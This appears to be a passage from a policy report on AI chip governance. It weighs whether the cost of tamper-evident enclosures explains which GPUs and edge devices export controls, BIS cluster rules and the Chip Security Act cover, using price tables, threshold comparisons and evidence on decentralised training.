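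| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | $4,999 | 4,100 | Exempt, as an edge module | 4.0% |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 14,700 | Covered | 4.9% |
| Nvidia L4 | $2,500 | 1,900 | Covered for its density | 8.0% |
| One Tenstorrent Wormhole chip | $700 | 1,900 | Probably not covered | 29% |
| Nvidia Orin Nano Super | $399 | 270 | Exempt, as an edge kit | 50% |

Export controls cover the L4 but exempt the RTX 5090 and the T5000, although an enclosure would take up twice as large a share of the L4's price as of either of theirs. The controls don't require anyone to modify a chip, so regulators had no reason to consider what an enclosure costs. But a mandate that borrowed the export list would include some data-centre cards that are expensive to protect relative to their price and leave out gaming cards that are cheaper to protect by the same measure.

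Limits on individual chips can miss boards that hold many chips. A Wormhole chip is large for its speed, with a density of about 2.8, so it falls just outside Mast's limits. A tray of 32 has a combined TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times an H100's. Mast's proposal also covers "functionally equivalent" products, which might include the tray. A chip-by-chip test would miss it, even though one enclosure around the tray costs much less than 32 separate ones.

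Makers also design chips to fit the limits. The H20 has a TPP just under 2,400. Because the existing controls cover fast gaming cards, Nvidia made a slower RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,750, just under the 4,800 limit. An enclosure mandate with a performance cutoff would encourage makers to do the same.

### Limits on a whole data centre or cluster

A newer US rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026, is based on the combined performance of the chips in a data centre. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, or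 300 B300s costing $13 million in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The cutoff depends on the amount of computing power and who uses it. BIS (2026) explains the cutoff by saying that customers could get around existing controls by renting chips in a third country. That explanation does not mention the cost of compliance.

Draft treaties set much lower limits. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that would put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, suggested in a book that year that the limit might be eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. These limits are based on the danger their proposers see in unmonitored computing power rather than on the cost of protecting a chip.

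A limit on cluster size still works a little like a price cutoff, because most Nvidia hardware costs a similar amount per unit of computing power. At late-2026 prices, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $190,000 as gaming cards, $270,000 as B300s and $380,000 as Orin Nano kits. Few private individuals would own a cluster that size. At a 5% tolerance, its owner could spend $9,000 to $19,000 on protection, before any allowance for false alarms. This budget might pay for one good enclosure around a server with seven B300s, but it comes to only $20 per kit for 950 scattered Orin Nanos.

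### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a better test of whether cost matters, because exporters would have to act on each chip they sell. Its purpose is to stop smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The original House text of May 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export.

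Later versions cover less hardware and would take effect more slowly. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website let the Secretary limit coverage to products marketed for AI data centres. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), another proposed addition to the defence bill, makes that limit compulsory. The amendment, by the act's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also exempts CPUs, network switches and all chips inside the United States, and gives the Secretary a year to impose the first requirements.

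Exporters might not have to change the hardware. Huizenga's list of mechanisms includes regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and signals that show roughly how far a chip is from a known server. The Senate bill as introduced, available from GovInfo, also counts "a physical security mechanism", so an enclosure could qualify. But Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes, or anything that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A tamper-evident seal would probably fit within those limits, but a tamper-responsive enclosure that burns out the chip probably would not.

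Stronger protection could come later. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would have to study ways to prevent tampering, including what they cost, how much they slow the chip and what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale. Those are most of the figures missing from the cost model. The Secretary could then take up to two more years to require the better mechanisms. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that they might therefore arrive about four years after the act passes. If it passed in December 2026, that would be the end of 2030.

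Under the text, the first mechanisms must be "cost-effective", and the Secretary has to analyse their costs within 210 days. The Secretary may also waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if existing export powers have failed to deal with foreign competition. These provisions compare American chips with foreign ones. They could delay or suspend the rule for everyone, but they give no reason to cover a $37,000 chip and exempt a $2,500 card.

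The act has wide support. The House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

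The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills under consideration for that package. Another is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the package in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 4 December, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills and that the text was expected within days. None of this was law yet, and the final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

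In their flexHEG work, Petrie and colleagues had hoped that export policy would lead to hardware requirements. They suggested requiring tamper protection through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set security conditions for some foreign data centres. BIS formally withdrew most of that rule in November 2026. If the Chip Security Act passes, its second stage will be the most likely replacement.

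### How much hardware to cover

Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. They argue that determined people will always find some unprotected computing power, so restricting small-scale use is largely futile. Their minimal rule for small users is a limit on cluster size. A chip could run without anyone's permission if it can confirm that it belongs to a small cluster with too little outgoing bandwidth to join a larger one.

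Under that rule, small users would avoid oversight but still pay for the enclosure, because the chip needs its guarantee processor and protective housing to enforce the limit. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a cluster below the threshold would need no special hardware. Even with the same cutoff, the two proposals could therefore impose very different costs on the owner of a single card.

Petrie and colleagues also give a reason to cover cheaper hardware. A developer could encrypt a frontier model so that it runs only on approved flexHEG devices with its safeguards in place. Every device that ran the model, including inference cards, would then need an enclosure. They consider verifying the AI in military drones too, though they say it would be very hard to stop an army from swapping out the protected chip in a war. The case for covering cheap devices therefore depends on whether a government wants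 to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

The price of each chip is largely irrelevant when protecting a whole rack or building, because adding an L4 to a guarded hall barely raises the cost of guarding it. This approach also suits existing chips, but it fails when the hardware leaves the hall. Location checks that use features already in the chip cost little and work wherever the chip goes, which is probably why Congress prefers them. However, an owner who copied the chip's identity key could send the expected signals from another machine. Petrie and colleagues think physically protecting the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

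Chipmakers and their allies object to the burden on exporters. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the technical objection to location checks is weak, but his account doesn't show that Nvidia could put its chips in tamper-evident enclosures cheaply.

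*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) calls for a defence bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry. The strongest version of this argument is that foreign buyers can choose other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a sealed enclosure that reports to Washington would make such a denial harder to believe. Lost sales could cost much more than the enclosures themselves, since the revenue from one $37,000 chip equals the price of 185 enclosures at $200 each.

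Nvidia also objects to outside control over products that customers have bought. In August 2025 its security chief compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system to control computing power could be abused. For example, whoever ran the servers for location checks could disable a chip by refusing to answer it. They propose requiring several states to approve each rule and guaranteeing that some computation is always allowed.

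This objection applies less to a tamper-evident enclosure, because the enclosure disables nothing. But people would still have to explain why they had opened their own gaming computers. That is a maintenance problem for a company with 10,000 GPUs, but it would be an intrusion for millions of private owners, and lawmakers could well decide against requiring the enclosure even if it were free.

### Whether buyers would move to uncovered hardware

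The main objection to covering only expensive hardware is that people who wanted to avoid the rules would switch to cheaper hardware. How much that matters depends on what they could do with it.

Training over the internet already works at a modest scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents, each with eight H100s. The servers exchanged updates only occasionally, which cut the data they sent by a factor of about 400. The GPUs achieved 36% of their theoretical speed, compared with 43% without the internet exchanges, so the exchanges reduced useful computing power by about a sixth.

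By March 2026 the Covenant project had trained a 72-billion-parameter model in a similar way, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is eight times the training compute of INTELLECT-1, but a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the largest internet training runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in roughly five years. But the internet projects started from a tiny base, and further growth needs many more participants.

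Both projects used data-centre GPUs, so they show that flagship hardware can work together from different places, but they are much weaker evidence that cheap devices could replace it. An enclosure on each GPU would still protect it anywhere. Distant training is a bigger problem for rules based on buildings or clusters. One of Prime Intellect's servers has eight H100s, which is half of MIRI's threshold. BIS and MIRI both count linked machines together, but an inspector first has to discover the link. Low-communication training also weakens the flexHEG limit on small clusters, because a connection that looks too slow for joint training may be fast enough.

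A more basic problem for small devices is memory. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model takes 160 gigabytes before any working space. That would fill 20 Orin Nano kits or five RTX 5090s. The devices would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and home connections are slow. Sending 10 gigabytes, or one byte per parameter, at 20 megabits a second takes over an hour. Pluralis Research opened a project in 2025 that splits a 7.5-billion-parameter model among volunteers' gaming cards, so this is not impossible, but it is still far from frontier training.

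A company could instead put gaming cards in a data centre. If the cards ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is optimistic without fast links between them, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 46,000 RTX 5090s. They would cost $230 million and draw 26 megawatts. A rule that exempted individual gaming cards could still cover a cluster of that size, which would be hard to hide.

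Cheap hardware is much better at running models than at training them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card could run open models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Earlier that year, an engineer ran the full version of DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a server with no GPU. The server cost about $6,000 and produced six to eight tokens a second, enough for one user willing to wait. The same machine would cost more now because memory prices have risen. Huizenga and Mast both exempt CPUs, so their rules would not cover the processors in that server, whatever the price.

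Exempting cheap hardware therefore weakens a limit on frontier training only slightly, but it greatly weakens any attempt to control who runs a model. Training and running a model are also becoming harder to separate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses much of its computing power to generate answers, and separate machines can do that part. Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Cheap cards could contribute to such training even if they could never do a model's initial training.

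### Makers, owners, old chips and enforcement

Besides cost, a reason to leave hardware out of a mandate is that many companies make it, since a mandate is easier to impose on a few. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's data-centre AI chips. Huizenga would put the obligations on chip designers and exempt factories that only fabricate chips. Petrie and colleagues would go further and have an international body monitor the relevant factories and register every powerful chip. Dozens of companies make edge chips, often on older processes that many factories can run, so it would be difficult to require enclosures from all of them, even if the enclosures were free.

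The number of owners matters even more. A regulator can deal with a few hundred data-centre companies, but gaming graphics cards have millions of owners, and checking scattered devices can cost as much as the devices themselves. Payment card companies can require protected readers because shops need them to take payments, but nobody has similar leverage over someone running an open model offline on their own computer.

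Existing chips are a problem at every price because almost none have an enclosure. Huizenga's requirements apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so they would mostly not cover a chip that stays with its foreign owner. BIS's rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses a chip it already has. Inspectors could seal old flagships in place, but someone would have to find and visit each old edge module.

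Enforcement may be weak even for flagship chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could move suspicious hardware before the auditors arrive. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, the Secretary to keep a list of every exported chip's location and user. Without that list, inspectors couldn't draw a random sample.

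The main obstacle to requiring an enclosure depends on the device. For flagships, cost is unlikely to be the obstacle unless an enclosure costs about $2,000 or more. A $200 enclosure could fit within a 5% cost tolerance for the RTX 5090 and the T5000, but current proposals exempt both because of their intended use. For the Orin Nano, price, ownership and enforcement all favour an exemption, so it would be hard to tell from an exemption which of them mattered.

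The L4, by contrast, sits in data centres, a major company makes it, and Mast's limits already cover it, so the obstacles to covering it, apart from cost, are fairly small. A $200 enclosure would cost 8% of its price. Cost is more likely to determine coverage for cheap data-centre cards like this one than for other hardware, at least where the cards can't share an enclosure.

### What would show that cost is the limit

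The clearest evidence that enclosure prices affect which hardware a rule covers would be a rule that covered the L40S and exempted the L4. Nvidia makes both, similar companies own them and both run in data centres, but the L4 costs a third as much. If the government's own analysis gave the enclosure's price as the reason for the exemption, there would be little doubt. The cost studies in Huizenga's text could provide that analysis if Commerce examined enclosures and published separate figures for each kind of hardware.

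A change in cost would be another test. The RTX 5090's price rise brought a $200 enclosure within a 5% tolerance, but no proposal to require enclosures on gaming cards seems to have followed. This is weak evidence, because no such requirement exists for data-centre chips either. The evidence would be stronger if a government already required enclosures on flagship chips and still left gaming cards out after enclosures became much cheaper.

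Sales data would also help. Suppose that after a mandate took effect, buyers of L4s switched to uncovered cards of similar speed while buyers of B300s kept buying B300s. A likely cause would be that the enclosure makes up a larger share of the L4's price. Researchers would have to rule out that buyers switched to avoid monitoring, perhaps by looking at countries where the government paid for the enclosures. If buyers there switched just as often, cheaper enclosures would not solve the problem.
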